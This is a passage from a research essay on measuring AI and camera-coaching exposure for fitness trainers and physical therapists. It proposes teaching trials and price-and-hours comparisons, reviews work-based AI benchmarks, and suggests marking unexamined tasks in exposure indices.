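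If the AI's results fell within a strict margin of the trainer's and the trainer clearly beat the programme alone, the exposure score of zero for correcting clients would be wrong, at least for beginners learning this exercise. If both trainers beat the AI, human judgement or company would matter, and the extra group with a companion would help to distinguish the two. If only the trainer in the room did better, a low exposure score would be right for in-person teaching but wrong for the running coach on video. Physical therapists would need a separate trial with patients, in which the comparison group should get the usual written exercises instead of no care. Any result would apply only to the version of the software tested, so researchers should keep that version fixed during the trial and repeat the AI group when a better one appears.

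### Where camera coaching arrives first

People may learn well from a camera and still pay for a trainer. To find out, economists could compare trainers' prices, hours and numbers in places where capable camera coaching arrives early and late. Apple has been adding languages to its redesigned Health app in stages, which may create such a comparison between countries. The simplest estimate subtracts the change in the late places from the change in the early ones:

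effect = (after − before) in early places − (after − before) in late places

If the price of a session rose from $50 to $52 in early places and from $48 to $53 in late ones, the estimated effect would be 2 − 5, or −$3. Prices alone would be ambiguous, so economists should read them together with hours:

| Price of a session | Trainers' hours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Clients are using software instead of trainers |
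| Falls | Rise | Software saves trainers time, and cheaper lessons attract clients |
| Rises | Rise | Software gets more people exercising, and some then hire a trainer |
| Rises | Fall | Clients with simple needs leave, and the rest buy fewer but dearer sessions |

The number of people entering the trade may change before either measure does, because a young person can choose another job more easily than an established trainer can. If more people entered while experienced trainers' pay fell, the camera would probably be doing the expert part of the work.

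Places that get the technology early are likely to be richer and have more people with new phones. They may also differ in how many new gyms they have, local wages or the use of weight-loss drugs. Economists could therefore compare activities within the same town, such as lifting, which the software covers, and partner dancing, if it does not. They could also compare trainers with massage therapists, who depend on some of the same household spending but do work that a camera cannot do. These comparisons would not solve every problem, since trainers who teach online can lose clients in another country, and people may avoid the trade because they expect good software before it exists.

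Release dates are also a poor measure of use. Using a national online survey that began in 2020 and has asked about generative AI since August 2024, Bick and colleagues found large differences in adoption among workers who do very similar jobs. A similar survey of the public could find former clients who now train with an app, whom surveys of trainers miss. If hours and prices did not change, economists could conclude that trainers were safe only if they knew that people used the software and that it worked. The teaching trial should therefore come first.

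### What existing tests can lend

Several groups already test AI on work rather than descriptions of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks for 44 occupations, built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared the AI's finished work with a person's without knowing which was which. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses 240 freelance projects with a known market value. In *DAYJOB* (2026), an AI agent gets a short request and a large collection of records, and passes only if it meets every point in the task's marking scheme.

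In all three, the AI has to produce something that experts can inspect, such as a report or an appeal letter, but a coach's correction produces only a change in the learner's movement. Researchers could still use the blind comparison by showing experts later attempts by two learners, one corrected by a person and the other by a machine.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work from people in the occupations concerned. The evaluations cover over 3,000 tasks based on O*NET, all of which can be done in text. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) compared the results by job family. Workers accepted between 50% and 69% of the answers in each family, a fairly narrow range, but the share of tasks that qualified for testing varied fivefold. The ranking of job families therefore depended mostly on the initial screening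 of tasks, which would exclude much of a physical instructor's work.

Such screening can remove most tasks even from office work. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a study for the Brookings Institution, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a language model list the materials and tools that a practical exam would need for each of 2,058 core O*NET tasks in business, computing and management. They kept the tasks that someone could do remotely using only text and data. Only 149 tasks (7.2%) qualified, including 9.8% of those in business and finance and 3.9% of those in computing.

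The language model then wrote each exam in six steps, from an overview to a program that marked the answers, and had to supply an answer key that scored at least 99% under that program. This requirement catches inconsistent exams but not exams that test the wrong skill. No human workers took the exams for comparison. The sample contained no coaches or trainers, and the closest occupation was fitness and wellness coordinators, who are managers.

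The method excludes video calls and live chat, so it could not yet test a trainer who corrects a client during a set. Adding video would solve only part of the problem. Several different cues might fix the same squat, so the examiner could not mark the trainer against an answer key, as with a tax return. Instead, a learner would have to try the squat again after the cue, and the trainer's mark would depend on how that attempt went.

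### Changes that index makers could make now

Index makers can score seeing, touching and being present separately before these tests are done. Sartor and colleagues provide a partial example. They divided what robots might do into 16 capabilities, including visual perception, sensing touch and force, physically assisting people, and communicating with them. They then had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities.

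Sartor and colleagues then combined the capabilities into one score and removed them one at a time. Removing physical assistance moved occupations by an average of 2.5 percentile points in the ranking. Removing touch moved them by only 0.4, the smallest effect of any capability. But the 52 abilities don't include touch, so this result doesn't show that touch matters little at work. They also warn that their index cannot represent a task that needs several capabilities at once.

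When a task needs several abilities at once, the lowest exposure score is more informative than the average. Suppose that supporting a patient's first squat after surgery scores 0.6 for seeing, 0.1 for touching and 0.3 for being present. The average is 0.33, but a machine that handles touch badly cannot replace the therapist, so 0.1 is a better guide to substitution. For a running coach on video, only the score for seeing would apply. A gym with an attendant on the floor could ignore the score for presence when considering camera coaching for healthy members.

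Tests should also measure cost separately from capability. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A single score combining capability and cost would hide the difference between tasks that robots cannot do and tasks that they can do but at too high a cost.

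Index makers could also write "not examined" where they now write zero. The reinforcement-learning index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink would need this mark for every task that its physical gate screened out. Some research on occupations already leaves such gaps. Yu gave loan interviewers no overall score, instead of treating the job as free of danger, because O*NET had flagged every danger rating for the occupation as unreliable.

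Mouchel and colleagues argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that scores should rest on evidence that readers can inspect. In their later index, models had to report whether the passages they received were relevant to the task, but they had to choose a label even when none was. An index could instead mark a task as not examined when the model reports that no passage was relevant.

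If the trainer's five watching and speaking tasks that scored zero in the hand-made labels were marked "not examined" instead, the other 16 tasks would average 8/16, or 0.50, and would cover 76% of the list. A reader who saw only the 0.50 might think the job's exposure had risen from 0.38. Index makers should therefore publish the share of tasks examined beside the score, along with the range of scores that the unexamined tasks allow.
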